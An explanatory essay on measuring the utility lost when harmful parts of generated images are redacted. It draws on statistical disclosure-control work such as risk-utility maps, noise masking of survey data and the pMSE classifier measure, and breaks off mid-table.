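# Measuring what is lost when harmful parts of AI output are redacted: lessons from data anonymization

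## What localized redaction is and how its cost is usually measured

Localized redaction is a safety technique for generative models, the AI systems that produce pictures, text or sound on request. It finds the harmful part of an output, blurs, covers or replaces that part, and leaves the rest unchanged. The most common safeguards block the whole output, so redaction should keep more of what the user wanted. Its developers support that claim with a small set of automatic image scores. Statistical agencies have a much older version of the same problem. They alter survey records before publication so that nobody can identify an individual respondent, and then have to determine what the altered records can still be used for.

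### From prompt to picture

Suppose a picture service for schools forbids images of smoking, and a user types: *an old man smoking a cigarette on a park bench, with a red bicycle beside him*. That text is the prompt. (Smoking is a mild harm as these things go, but deployed services do commonly restrict it, and a cigarette is usefully small.)

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stable Diffusion, a popular open text-to-image model, would handle the request. A text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The model then starts from a compressed grid of random noise that represents the picture. A neural network, guided by the embedding, estimates how much of the grid is noise. The program subtracts a scaled version of that estimate and repeats the step on the slightly cleaner grid.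 After the last round, a decoder expands the grid into pixels. The number of rounds needed varies by model. In *REVISION*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran one model for 4 rounds and another for 28.

The starting noise comes from a random-number generator, which is initialized with a number called the seed. The same model, prompt and seed always give the same picture, while a new seed gives a different one. If the model is run twice with the same prompt and seed, once with the safety step on and once with it off, any difference between the two pictures therefore comes from the safety step. The picture made with the safety step off is called the *undefended output*. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses it as the reference for this comparison.

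### Four responses to one request

The service can reject a prompt before generating an image. Usually, a filter compares the prompt's embedding with those of known forbidden prompts and rejects the prompt if it is too close to any of them. The user then gets a message instead of an image.

It can also draw the picture, run a checker over the result and return a black rectangle. In both cases the bench and the bicycle are lost along with the cigarette. A false alarm removes just as much, and false alarms can be frequent. Zhang and colleagues cite a rate as high as 99% for existing filters and nudity detectors on harmless images. Another drawback of blocking is that a user who gets a black rectangle learns that this wording failed and can try another.

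Redaction is the third response. The system locates the cigarette, marks a region around it and alters only that region. The *mask* is the set of pixels (or, in a text, words) that the redaction may change. *Disciplined Diffusion* does the last step by blurring, with the formula

$$x = (1-m)\,x_0 + m\,\tilde{x}$$

where $x_0$ is the provisional picture, $\tilde{x}$ is a blurred copy of it, and $m$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Wherever $m$ is 0, the original pixel survives exactly. *REVISION* redraws the region instead, so that the old man would end up holding nothing, or something harmless.

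Finally, the developer can change the model so that it cannot draw cigarettes at all. Researchers call this concept erasure, and it usually means retraining part of the network. It involves no mask, and the model uses the altered network for every later picture, including those for users who never mentioned smoking. Erasing pornography, for instance, can damage ordinary portraits because both contain the texture of human skin.

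Each response to harmful content can be judged by its *utility loss*, the drop in how well the output serves a legitimate purpose, and its *residual risk*, the harm still possible after the alteration. For a picture of a man smoking, replacing the whole image with a black rectangle removes all the risk and all the utility. A faint blur over the cigarette preserves nearly all the utility but leaves most of the risk, since the smoke is still visible. A wider mask would cover the smoke, but also the man's hand and half his face.

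### What the image scores measure

Most of the evidence about utility loss comes from four scores. Three compare one image with another, and the fourth compares an image with a text.

The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. Subtract one picture from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them; the result is the mean squared error, MSE. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, as *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026) defines it,

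$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

in decibels. Higher means closer, and two identical pictures score infinity. PSNR responds to any change of any pixel, which makes it a good check that an area really did stay untouched. It is a poor guide to what a change destroyed. Take a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and brighten every pixel by 1/32 of the range, a slight overall lightening. The PSNR is 30.1 dB. Now leave the picture alone except for a square of 64 by 64 pixels, say the old man's face, and shift every pixel there by half the range. The PSNR is again 30.1 dB.

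The structural similarity index (SSIM) was meant to improve on PSNR. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) slide a small window over both pictures and compare average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains after adjusting for those two. The product of the three comparisons is the window's score, and the average over all windows is the picture's score. Identical pictures score 1. To demonstrate the index, they distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, tuning each to the same mean squared error, so PSNR was about 25 dB for all five. SSIM was 0.99 after a uniform shift in brightness, but 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy compression, so it picks up lost detail that PSNR misses. But because the final average gives every window equal weight, a small ruined patch barely lowers the score of a large picture that is otherwise intact. Wang and colleagues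 mention that some regions could be weighted more heavily, but they did not do this.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network already trained on a vision task, typically object recognition. It measures how far apart the network's internal responses are at several layers, weights the differences, averages them over the picture and adds up the layers. A lower score means the pictures are more alike. The weights are based on the choices of people who looked at a small patch and two distorted versions of it and picked the version closer to the original. LPIPS matches such choices better than PSNR or SSIM do, particularly for blur, which people see as a large change although the squared error is small. This makes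 it useful for measuring redaction, since blurring is a standard way to redact.

The patches were only 64 pixels wide, though, because the researchers wanted judgments of low-level similarity with as little interference from meaning as possible. They also point out that similarity has many senses, and ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. No single scale can settle that for everyone. *CLPIPS* (2026) criticizes LPIPS for ignoring whether a given user cares about colour, composition or content. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) adds that a picture can have a low LPIPS score and still fail at a task because one small detail is wrong.

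When PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are used to compare redacted output with the undefended output, a system that does nothing gets the best possible score. *MiVE* (2026) found a similar problem in video editing, where good edits get worse SSIM and LPIPS scores because they change the scene, while failed edits can score well by leaving more of the original in place.

The usual remedy is to leave the edited region out of the calculation, so that a successful removal doesn't count against the system. *One Evaluation Is Enough* and *REVISION* both compute the three scores only on pixels outside the region marked for editing, to measure *background fidelity*. A system that changes nothing still gets a perfect score, so background fidelity means little without a separate measure of residual risk. It also excludes damage inside the region, such as damage to the man's mouth and fingers if the box around the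 cigarette includes them, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

CLIP score needs no reference picture. CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, whose developers trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and its own caption produce similar lists of numbers. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed using the similarity to judge captions:

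$$\text{CLIP-S} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Here $c$ is the list for the caption, $v$ is the list for the picture, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. Image-generation researchers reversed the method to judge pictures against prompts. They often report the plain cosine multiplied by 100, so 0.245 appears as 24.5.

CLIP score is decent at detecting whether a picture contains the main things mentioned in a text. When Hessel and colleagues paired a true caption with a copy in which one noun was wrong ("motorcycle" for "bicycle"), the true one scored higher 87.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the score often misses finer details. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) attributes its weakness on particular regions partly to the fact that CLIP reduces the whole picture to a single list of numbers. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports that the score stays high when a model swaps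 the colours of two subjects, since every word in the prompt still matches something in the picture. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that moving a dog from the centre of a picture to its edge removed "dog" from the concepts that weighed heavily in CLIP's numbers.

In the broadest check against human opinion, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic measures with people's ratings of 2,400 generated images, across eight kinds of prompt. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure put the images in the same order as the raters. CLIP's correlations ranged from 0.22 for prompts that specify a number of objects to 0.54 for prompts about texture, and it was not among the top measures for any kind of prompt. Its scores also cluster in the middle of the scale, so a good image and a mediocre one can score nearly the same.

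A cigarette is close to the worst case for a CLIP score. After *REVISION* edited its smoking pictures, the score comparing their match to the safe description with their match to the smoking one barely moved, from −0.100 to −0.090. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how few pixels a cigarette occupies. They may well be right, but failed edits would produce much the same score.

*Disciplined Diffusion* and similar work count a low CLIP score as success on harmful prompts, because the picture has drifted away from what the user asked for, and a high score as success on harmless prompts. The school user's prompt is partly harmful and partly harmless, so a lower score after redaction could mean that the picture lost the cigarette or that it lost the bicycle.

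Researchers mostly get round this by measuring utility on other prompts, typically captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions by people. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) follows the usual practice for concept erasure, using CLIP score and FID, which compares the overall statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Such a test shows whether users with innocent requests still get decent pictures. This is worth checking for concept erasure, because a change to the model could damage anything, but it is a weak test of redaction. A redactor that does nothing on harmless prompts will match the undefended model by construction, and the result doesn't show how redaction affects the person who wanted the bench and the bicycle.

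### The same problem in survey data

An agency that wants to publish survey records can begin by deleting names and identity numbers. Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001), in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*, explain why this is rarely enough. Marketing files, credit databases and voter lists contain names and are cheap to obtain, and anyone who has one can match its entries to the nameless records using the details that both contain. A successful match is called a *re-identification*. To make matching harder, agencies also add random noise, swap values between records, suppress some answers, or report income only in bands of $5,000. These methods, known together as *disclosure control*, also damage analysis, sometimes badly. Reporting income in bands preserves some information about it, but Duncan and colleagues note that coarsening gender removes it entirely.

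Their name for the adversary is the *data snooper*, and the definition is narrower than it sounds. A hacker who breaks into the agency's computers is not one. A snooper has legitimate access to the published file, the same file that honest analysts use, and wants something from it that the agency never meant to give. A user who tries to coax forbidden pictures out of a public image service is in much the same position, with the same access as everybody else. The other roles line up too:

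| Anonymizing data | Redacting a generated output |
|---|---|
| Original records | Undefended output |
| Sensitive detail | Harmful region |
| Data snooper | Person seeking the harm |
| Analyst | Legitimate requester |
| Disclosure risk | Residual risk |

The analogy is loose in places (a survey respondent is a real person to whom the agency made a promise, and the old man on the bench is not), but it holds for measurement. Duncan and colleagues define data utility as the usefulness of the released data *for legitimate purposes*. Applying that definition requires deciding whom the data should be useful to, for what, and compared with what. People who use an image score can skip those decisions.

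How much a redaction loses depends on the user, the purpose and the baseline. In the park scene, a teacher who needs a bicycle for a worksheet loses nothing if a blur covers the old man's mouth, but an illustrator who wanted his expression loses what she needed. Both receive the same file with the same LPIPS score. Even ratings of plain visual quality depend on the purpose, and Wang and colleagues note that people rate the same image differently when their instructions differ. Almost any redaction is a gain over a black rectangle, but nearly always a loss compared with the undefended output. A third possible baseline is the picture the model would have drawn had the user left the cigarette out of the prompt, which is arguably the most that a legitimate requester could expect from a service that forbids images of smoking. Reporting only an LPIPS score implicitly treats the user as an average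 judge of small patches, the purpose as visual similarity, and the baseline as whichever picture the researchers chose as the reference.

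## Adding noise to a housing survey: the first map of risk against usefulness

Duncan and colleagues choose their user, purpose and baseline explicitly. For each way of altering a dataset, they compute a disclosure risk, R, and a data utility, U, and plot the pair as a point on a chart, with utility along the bottom and risk up the side. As the alteration gets stronger, the points trace a curve. They call the chart an R-U confidentiality map, and later work often calls it a *risk-utility map*. Duncan and Fienberg had published a rudimentary version in 1999. The 2001 paper added a theory and tried it on real surveys.

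### Looking for 771 households among 64,998

The paper's opening example reuses an experiment on the 1993 Annual Housing Survey, a public file of 64,998 records. Each record describes a home and includes up to five amounts of money: household income, the home's value, the mortgage payment, maintenance costs and property tax. The experimenters added random noise to these amounts. The noise had the same correlations as the data, so expensive homes still tended to have large mortgages. One parameter, λ², set the strength of the noise, which inflated every variance by a factor of 1 + λ².

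To measure risk, the experimenters acted as the snooper. They picked 771 records with unusual combinations of features such as bedrooms, bathrooms and year of construction. They assumed the snooper already had the original values for these homes, and used record-linkage software to look for each home in the noisy file. The software counted a match as definite only when all five amounts agreed to within a set percentage. R is the share of the 771 records that the software matched correctly.

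To measure utility, Duncan and colleagues imagine an analyst who wants to estimate an average, such as mean income. Noise makes the variance of that estimate 1 + λ² times as large, so they set U = 1/(1 + λ²), which is 1 for the original data. They derived this half of the map algebraically, without running an analysis on the noisy file.

| Noise, λ² | Utility | Correct matches out of 771 | Risk |
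|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 126 | 16.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 99 | 12.8% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 92 | 11.9% |
| 0.23 | 0.81 | 85 | 11.0% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 82 | 10.6% |

Between the last two rows, utility falls from 0.81 to 0.10 and the snooper matches only three fewer households. Duncan and colleagues conclude that raising λ² beyond about 0.2 has little value. The counts arguably support stopping at a much lower value. At λ² = 0.03, the noise already prevented 27 of the 44 matches it would ever prevent, and it reduced the analyst's utility by only 3%.

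Risk stops falling because the procedure added no noise to some of the records. Most of the households that the software could still find at λ² = 9 had blanks for several amounts, and the rest of their amounts were at the survey's caps (the file gives every income above $100,000 as the cap). The procedure left blanks and caps unchanged, so adding more noise elsewhere did not hide these households. An image redactor can fail in the same way. A heavier blur on the cigarette won't conceal that the old man is smoking if the mask doesn't cover the smoke above his head.

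The experiment is close to a worst case, as Duncan and colleagues acknowledge. Their snooper has a perfect copy of the original data, and the targets are households chosen for being unusual. A real snooper would have older records with errors, and usually couldn't be sure that the target had taken part in the survey. The software also made between 52 and 55 wrong definite matches at every noise level. At the heaviest noise, about two in five of the matches it declared were false, and a snooper would have had no way to tell which. So 11% probably overstates the danger, though the experiment can't show by how much.

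### Deriving the curve

To see where such a curve comes from, Duncan and colleagues strip the problem down to one column of numbers, say the incomes of $n$ people drawn from a population with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The agency publishes

$$Y_i = X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $X_i$ is a person's true income and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\lambda^2$. (Here $\lambda^2$ is the variance of the noise itself. In the housing experiment it was a multiple of the data's variance. The two agree when $\sigma^2 = 1$, as in the example below.)

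The analyst estimates $\mu$ by averaging the published incomes. The noise has mean zero, so the estimate is right on average. Each published income has variance $\sigma^2 + \lambda^2$, and averaging $n$ independent values divides that by $n$. The analyst's mean squared error is therefore $(\sigma^2 + \lambda^2)/n$, and utility is its reciprocal:

$$U = \frac{n}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}$$

The snooper wants one person's income. Risk is the reciprocal of the snooper's mean squared error, so a more accurate guess means a higher risk. A snooper who knows which record belongs to the target can simply read off the published income, which is wrong by exactly $\varepsilon_i$. The mean squared error is $\lambda^2$, and

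$$R = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

With no noise, R is infinite, because the snooper then knows the income exactly.

Noise works in the housing survey because the analyst averages over many records, which cancels most of it, while a snooper needs a single record and gets the noise in full. This advantage doesn't carry over to images, because someone looking at one redacted picture has nothing to average over. A blur strong enough to stop a person seeking the harmful content usually hides the same detail from the legitimate requester.

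Duncan and colleagues work through a case with 200 records, a variance of 1 and a maximum tolerable risk of 5. A risk of 5 means a mean squared error of 0.2, so the snooper's guess is typically off by about 0.45 standard deviations. Setting $1/\lambda^2 = 5$ gives $\lambda^2 = 0.2$ and a utility of 200/1.2, or about 167. They report 0.21 and 165, which puts the risk slightly below the limit. The original data would have a utility of 200, so meeting the limit reduces the data's utility to the analyst by roughly a sixth.

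### How risk depends on what the snooper knows

Now suppose that the snooper can't tell which record is the target's. The best guess available is the published average. It has two sources of error: the average is itself uncertain, and the target may be far from average. For a target at a typical distance from the mean, the risk is

$$R = \frac{n}{(n+1)\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}$$

With 200 records and no noise, this is 200/201, or just under 1. The limit was 5, so the agency could publish the original incomes and keep all the utility. The file is the same in both cases, and only the snooper's knowledge has changed. Duncan and colleagues infer that anything that makes a target's record harder to pinpoint is valuable. Publishing only a sample of the population helps, because even a perfect match might then belong to someone else with the same details.

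Oddly, this measure rates a person with exactly average income as the most exposed, even though anybody could guess that income from the published mean whether or not the person answered the survey. For this target, the snooper's error reduces to the analyst's error, so R equals U, which is 200 with no noise. Duncan and colleagues leave the agency to decide whether disclosing values near the mean would have serious consequences. That seems sensible, but it shows that R measures how accurate a guess is without measuring how much harm it does.

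Snoopers can also have partial knowledge. Someone might know that the target is among the richest 1% in town without being able to find the record. Duncan and colleagues model this snooper as taking the 99th percentile of the published incomes as the guess. Putting the values from their example into their formulas, with normally distributed data and noise, gives these risks:

| What the snooper knows | λ² = 0.1 | λ² = 0.21 | λ² = 1 | λ² = 3 |
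|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a typical target belongs to the population | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Which record is the target's | 10 | 4.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| That the target is at the 99th percentile | 11.2 | 7.2 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| *Utility for the analyst* | *182* | *165* | *100* | *50* |

At λ² = 0.21, the level that was supposed to satisfy the limit of 5, the snooper who knows the percentile has a risk score of 7.2. An agency that had tested only record linkage would wrongly believe that its richest respondents were safe. Under heavy noise, the ranking of the two attacks reverses. The noise stretches the whole distribution, so the 99th percentile of the published incomes is far above the true one and becomes a bad guess. However, a snooper who knows how strong the noise was could correct for the stretching. Publishing λ² may help honest analysts for the same reason, so the agency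 has to weigh that benefit against the risk when deciding whether to publish it.

Duncan and colleagues also used real data, the household incomes of part-time private-school teachers from a 1994–95 survey, which averaged $20,100 and ranged from $2,000 to $95,200. They simulated 200 noisy copies at each noise level, replacing any negative income with zero, and required the snooper's typical error to be at least $5,000. If the snooper knew that the target had the highest income, noise with 12% of the data's variance was enough, and the file kept 89% of its utility. If the snooper knew that the target had the lowest income, no amount of noise was enough, because the lowest published income can't go below zero, which is only $2,000 from the true figure.

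Duncan and colleagues also tried doubling the variance of the noise only for incomes above $35,000. This met the same limit for a target at the 99th percentile and left the analyst with more utility than equal noise for everyone. It is the closest the paper comes to localized redaction, and it is modest evidence for altering data where the risk is. However, this is one map for one kind of snooper, and they warn that an agency can't choose a method on that basis.

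Utility depends on what the analyst wants to estimate, just as risk depends on the snooper. In *Database Security and Confidentiality*, Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2004) extended the theory to several variables and considered an analyst who fits a straight line to predict one variable from another. If the agency has masked both variables with noise that matches their correlations, the estimated slope is still right on average and no less precise than before. If the agency has masked only the predictor, the estimated slope shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ². With λ² = 0.2, a true slope of 10 comes out at about 8.3, and collecting more records doesn't reduce this bias. Noise of that strength would barely affect an estimate of the mean.

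### Choosing a point on the map

A map shows what each option costs, but somebody still has to pick one. Gomatam, Karr and Sanil (2004), in *Data Swapping as a Decision Problem*, set out two ways to do it. One is to fix the highest acceptable risk, α, and take the most useful release that stays within it:

$$\max_{d}\; U(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(d) \le \alpha$$

where $d$ runs over the candidate releases. This is what Duncan and colleagues did with their limit of 5. It gives a single answer, but the agency has to be able to say what α is.

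The alternative needs no α. The agency discards a candidate if another is at least as good on both risk and utility and strictly better on one of them. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto frontier*. Moving from one of these to another always gives up some safety or some utility, so the agency must still judge how much risk a given amount of utility is worth. The best release under a risk limit is always on the frontier (ties aside), because any candidate that ruled it out would also be within the limit and would have been the better pick.

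Gomatam and colleagues compared risk with usefulness on 48,842 records from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. They protected the records by swapping values between randomly chosen pairs. An agency using this method has to decide which variables to swap and in how many records. Eight variables, swapped singly or in pairs at three rates (1%, 2% and 10%), gave 108 options. They measured risk as the share of unswapped records with a combination of traits that at most two people in the file had, and usefulness by how little the swapping distorted the table of combinations. At the 2% rate with a risk limit of 0.014, the best choice was to swap sex and type of employer.

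Whether a candidate is on the frontier depends on which others it is compared with. When Gomatam and colleagues compared only the candidates with a 10% swap rate, swapping education was on the frontier. When they pooled all three rates, many of the swaps at lower rates beat it. Similarly, a redaction method that nothing beats in its own paper may have been compared only with weak alternatives.

The results also depend on chance. Gomatam and colleagues repeated each of eight swaps 100 times on a file of school administrators, changing only the random seed, and each swap produced a scatter of points. They describe the variation as "non-trivial but not dramatic". The broad differences between variables still stood out clearly, but two methods that lie close together could change places with a different seed.

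Neither rule specifies how to measure utility. Karr, Kohnen and colleagues (2006) restate the rules in *A Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Data Altered to Protect Confidentiality*, but focus mainly on how to choose that measure.

### Maps with many measures

A map has two axes, and evaluators now tend to report more than two numbers. With five measures of risk and five of utility there are 25 possible maps, and a method can look good on some of them and bad on others. Thees, Müller and Templ (2025, revised 2026) take up this problem in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*. They extend dominance to any number of measures. Let $u_{ik}$ be method $i$'s score on utility measure $k$, where higher is better, and $r_{i\ell}$ its score on risk measure $\ell$, where lower is better. Method $i$ *dominates* method $j$ if

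$$u_{ik} \ge u_{jk} \text{ for every } k \quad\text{and}\quad r_{i\ell} \le r_{j\ell} \text{ for every } \ell$$

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. The frontier consists of the methods that no other method dominates.

An advantage of this definition is that the units don't matter, because it compares the methods one measure at a time. Replacing a score with its logarithm or square root gives the same frontier, as long as the order of the methods on that measure stays the same.

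But the test gets harder to pass with every measure added, because a single loss is enough to prevent dominance. If every score were an independent coin toss, a method would beat a given rival on both of two measures one time in four, and on all ten of ten measures about one time in a thousand. Real scores aren't independent, and measures of the same kind often agree, but risk and utility tend to pull in opposite directions, which makes dominance rarer still. As Thees and colleagues note, most methods then end up on the frontier, so it no longer narrows the choice. Studies of image redaction that report PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, CLIP score and FID side by side can have the same problem, because almost any system will do better than its rivals on some measure.

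The common way out is to average the utility scores into one composite and the risk scores into another, which brings back a map with two axes. The scores then need a common scale, since a proportion between 0 and 1 would otherwise disappear next to a distance in the hundreds. Min-max scaling sets the worst and best observed values to 0 and 1. Standardizing, also called z-scoring, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both are routine, and the choice between them may look like a technicality. Thees and colleagues constructed an example with four methods to show that it isn't:

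| Method | Utility 1 | Utility 2 | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Raw average | Min-max | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 62.2 | 0.89 | 152.2 | dominated | dominated | dominated |
| B | 0.62 | 65.0 | 0.47 | 112.3 | dominated | frontier | frontier |
| C | 0.33 | 145.9 | 0.12 | 154.2 | frontier | frontier | frontier |
| D | 0.06 | 127.5 | 0.71 | 98.8 | frontier | frontier | dominated |

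On the four original measures, no method dominates another. D dominates B when the raw measures are averaged, B dominates D after standardizing, and both are on the frontier with min-max scaling. Method A has the best score on the first utility measure but loses in all three cases. The methods and their outputs are the same in the last three columns. The scaling determines how much each measure counts, so it acts as a set of weights that nobody chose deliberately. Min-max scaling also depends on which methods are compared, so adding one very bad method can change the order of two others.

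Thees and colleagues use composites anyway, because people can interpret them. They compared eight programs that generate artificial survey records, running each ten times on Austrian income data, with five measures of risk and five of utility. On min-max composites, four of the eight programs were on the frontier. The risk measures mostly moved together, as did the utility measures, which makes averaging them more defensible. They still recommend looking at the individual scores first, since an average can hide a serious weakness. An average risk of 0.3 across five measures could mean 0.3 on each, or 1 (certain disclosure) on one and 0.125 on the other four.

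That makes a limit on composite risk hard to interpret. In their discussion of composite maps, Thees and colleagues advise against drawing one, although their closing recommendations list a risk threshold as a useful addition. Setting a separate limit for each risk measure avoids the averaging, but it only works if someone can say what each limit should be.

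## Masking a labour survey: which measure of usefulness to trust

Karr and colleagues altered an extract from the Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, in eight ways and scored each altered file for usefulness. Statisticians call such alteration *masking*, a different sense of the word from the mask in image redaction. They used familiar masking methods but a new way of scoring, and the scores often conflicted.

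A *narrow* utility measure shows precisely how much masking degrades one specified analysis, such as a regression that predicts income from age. But an agency that picks its masking method by this score may publish a file that is unfit for every other analysis, and the people who download the file can't tell. A *broad* measure compares the altered file as a whole with the original. Karr and colleagues expect it to favour files that are "pretty good" for a number of purposes and really good for none. It also tends to give nearly the same score to quite different files. In image redaction, checking whether the picture still shows a red bicycle is a narrow measure, and LPIPS is a broad one.

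### Comparing confidence intervals

A regression estimates how much an outcome changes with each of several predictors. Each estimate, or coefficient, comes with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the data reasonably support. Karr and colleagues run the same regression on the original and the altered file and measure how far the two intervals for each coefficient overlap. If the original interval runs from $L_o$ to $U_o$, the altered one from $L_r$ to $U_r$, and the stretch they share has length $w$, the relative overlap is

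$$J = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w}{U_o-L_o} + \frac{w}{U_r-L_r}\right]$$

The score for the whole regression is the average of $J$ over its coefficients.

In one example, the original interval is (8, 10), and two candidate releases give (−12, 30) and (3, 15). Both contain the original interval, so the length of the overlap, $w$, is 2 in each case. The wider interval scores ½(2/2 + 2/42), or 0.52, and the narrower one scores ½(2/2 + 2/12), or 0.58. If the formula divided only by the length of the original interval, both would score a perfect 1.

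The order is right, since the wide interval doesn't show whether the coefficient is positive, but the gap is small. Any interval that contains the original one scores at least 0.5, however wide it is. An interval of (9, 11), as precise as the original but shifted by 1, scores exactly 0.5, slightly below the useless (−12, 30). A score near 0.5 can therefore mean a moderate error or a ruined analysis, and an evaluator has to look at the intervals to find out which.

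Karr and colleagues used a version with probabilities in place of lengths for their experiments. It averages two probabilities. The first is the probability, based on the original data, that the coefficient lies in the altered interval. The second is the probability, based on the altered data, that it lies in the original interval. Identical intervals score 0.95. Intervals that are well apart score about 0, regardless of the distance between them. A stricter variant, *ellipsoid overlap*, treats all the coefficients jointly, so one badly wrong coefficient can bring the score close to 0 even if the others are fine.

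### Comparing whole distributions

Their broad measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let $f_o(x)$ be the density of the original data at a combination of values $x$ (roughly, how common such records are), and $f_r(x)$ the density of the altered data. Then

$$D = \int f_r(x)\,\log\frac{f_r(x)}{f_o(x)}\,dx$$

The logarithm is positive where the altered file has too many records of a given kind and negative where it has too few, and the integral averages it over the altered file. The result is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit, so a lower score means more utility. In principle, a file with a small divergence should also score well on every other reasonable measure.

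Computing the divergence requires estimating both densities first, which may be infeasible with three or more variables. If both files follow a normal distribution, a shortcut formula needs only their means and covariances. The survey's incomes aren't normally distributed, so Karr and colleagues left the divergence out of that test and computed it only on simulated data.

### Eight ways to mask the same file

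The survey extract had 1,080 records and 12 amounts of money. Karr and colleagues assumed a snooper who knew six of the amounts exactly, each of which was enough to single out every person in the file. Their regression predicted adjusted gross income from five other amounts, including taxable income and federal tax. (Few labour economists would run it, since taxable income is adjusted gross income minus deductions.)

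For an agency that tolerates a 10% rate of correct links, adding noise was the best choice under both overlap measures. Sorting each variable separately and replacing values with averages of ten neighbours was slightly more useful but far riskier. Rank swapping, which exchanges values between people of similar rank, was only modestly safer than noise and severely damaged the regression.

Karr and colleagues then simulated datasets of 10,000 records with three, six or ten variables, weakly or strongly correlated, and let the snooper know all the variables. These are the results for ten strongly correlated variables:

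| Masking method | Interval overlap | Ellipsoid overlap | Divergence (lower is better) | Correct links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with 16% of the data's variance | 0.904 | 0.827 | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Averages of 3 records, grouped on all variables | 0.843 | 0.539 | 1.359 | 28.1% |
| Averages of 3, sorted by principal component | 0.811 | 0.108 | 4.051 | 4.3% |
| Averages of 3, sorted by sum of standardized values | 0.750 | 0.367 | 4.072 | 3.2% |
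| Averages of 10, each variable separately | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.027 | 98.5% |
| Resampling (averages of 3 random draws of the same rank) | 0.487 | 0.000 | 0.118 | 83.3% |
| Averages of 7, three variables at a time | 0.118 | 0.000 | 1.736 | 41.9% |
| Rank swapping within 15% of the file | 0.097 | 0.000 | 5.908 | 0.4% |

Separate averaging ranks first on divergence because ten neighbours in a sorted list of 10,000 are nearly equal, so averaging them hardly changes the data. That is also why the software could link 98.5% of the records. The same method ranks fifth on interval overlap. Averaging by principal component (the single axis along which the records vary most) ranks third on interval overlap and sixth on divergence. Even its two scores for the same regression differ widely, at 0.811 with the coefficients taken one by one and 0.108 with them taken together.

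Noise scores well on every measure, partly because the regression doesn't reveal its main defect. The noise has the same correlations as the data, so it leaves slopes unchanged on average, but it inflates every variance by 16%. An analyst studying inequality would therefore get a wrong answer from a file that scores well on both overlap measures. The divergence does reflect the inflation, which alone produces a value between 0.05 and 0.06 for ten normal variables, depending on which file comes first in the formula. That accounts for noise's entire divergence score.

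The divergence was also the most lenient measure. Of the 48 cases (eight methods on each of six simulated datasets), 31 were on the frontier of the risk-utility map when utility was measured by the divergence, compared with 20 when it was measured by interval overlap. Resampling reached the frontier in three of the six datasets under the divergence, but in none under either overlap measure. Karr and colleagues attribute such differences to the divergence's low power to discriminate.

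They also ran regressions that left out important predictors, as a careless analyst might. Some masked files then gave results that barely resembled those from the original data, and several of the averaging methods did especially badly. This shows the weakness of the narrow measure, and they advise checking several analyses. An agency could choose representative analyses from published research, then weight and combine their scores. It could also count the coefficients that change sign, since those would lead an analyst to report an effect in the wrong direction.

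### Training a classifier to tell the files apart

Woo, Reiter and colleagues (2009), in *Global Measures of Data Utility for Microdata Masked for Disclosure Limitation*, looked for a better broad measure. Their most successful candidate, now usually called pMSE, avoids estimating densities. The evaluator stacks the original and altered files into one, labels each record by its origin, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the record's values. The classifier gives each record $i$ a propensity score $\hat p_i$, its estimated probability of coming from the altered file. With $N$ records in the stack and a share $c$ from the altered file,

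$$\mathrm{pMSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - c)^2$$

When the files are the same size, $c$ is ½. If the classifier can't tell them apart, every $\hat p_i$ is about ½ and the score is about 0. If it separates them perfectly, the score is ¼. A classifier that gave 0.6 to every altered record and 0.4 to every original one would produce a score of 0.01.

The result depends heavily on the classifier. Woo and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated records of two correlated variables, both with many extreme values. One of their altered files was deliberately bad. They drew it from a normal distribution with the right means, variances and correlation, which removed most of the extremes. They then fitted two versions of logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no label. The simple version used the variables, their squares and their product. The richer one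 added cubes and the product of the squares. For comparison, a third measure took the average squared gap between the two files' cumulative distributions, that is, between the shares of records below each pair of values. All scores in the table are multiplied by 20,000, and lower is better:

| Altered file | pMSE, simple classifier | pMSE, richer classifier | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad simulation | 0.000 | 597 | 282 |
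| Averages of 3 | 16.0 | 32.9 | 12.2 |
| Averages of 3 plus noise | 0.002 | 1.06 | 89.2 |
| Rank swapping | 10.0 | 18.3 | 0.127 |

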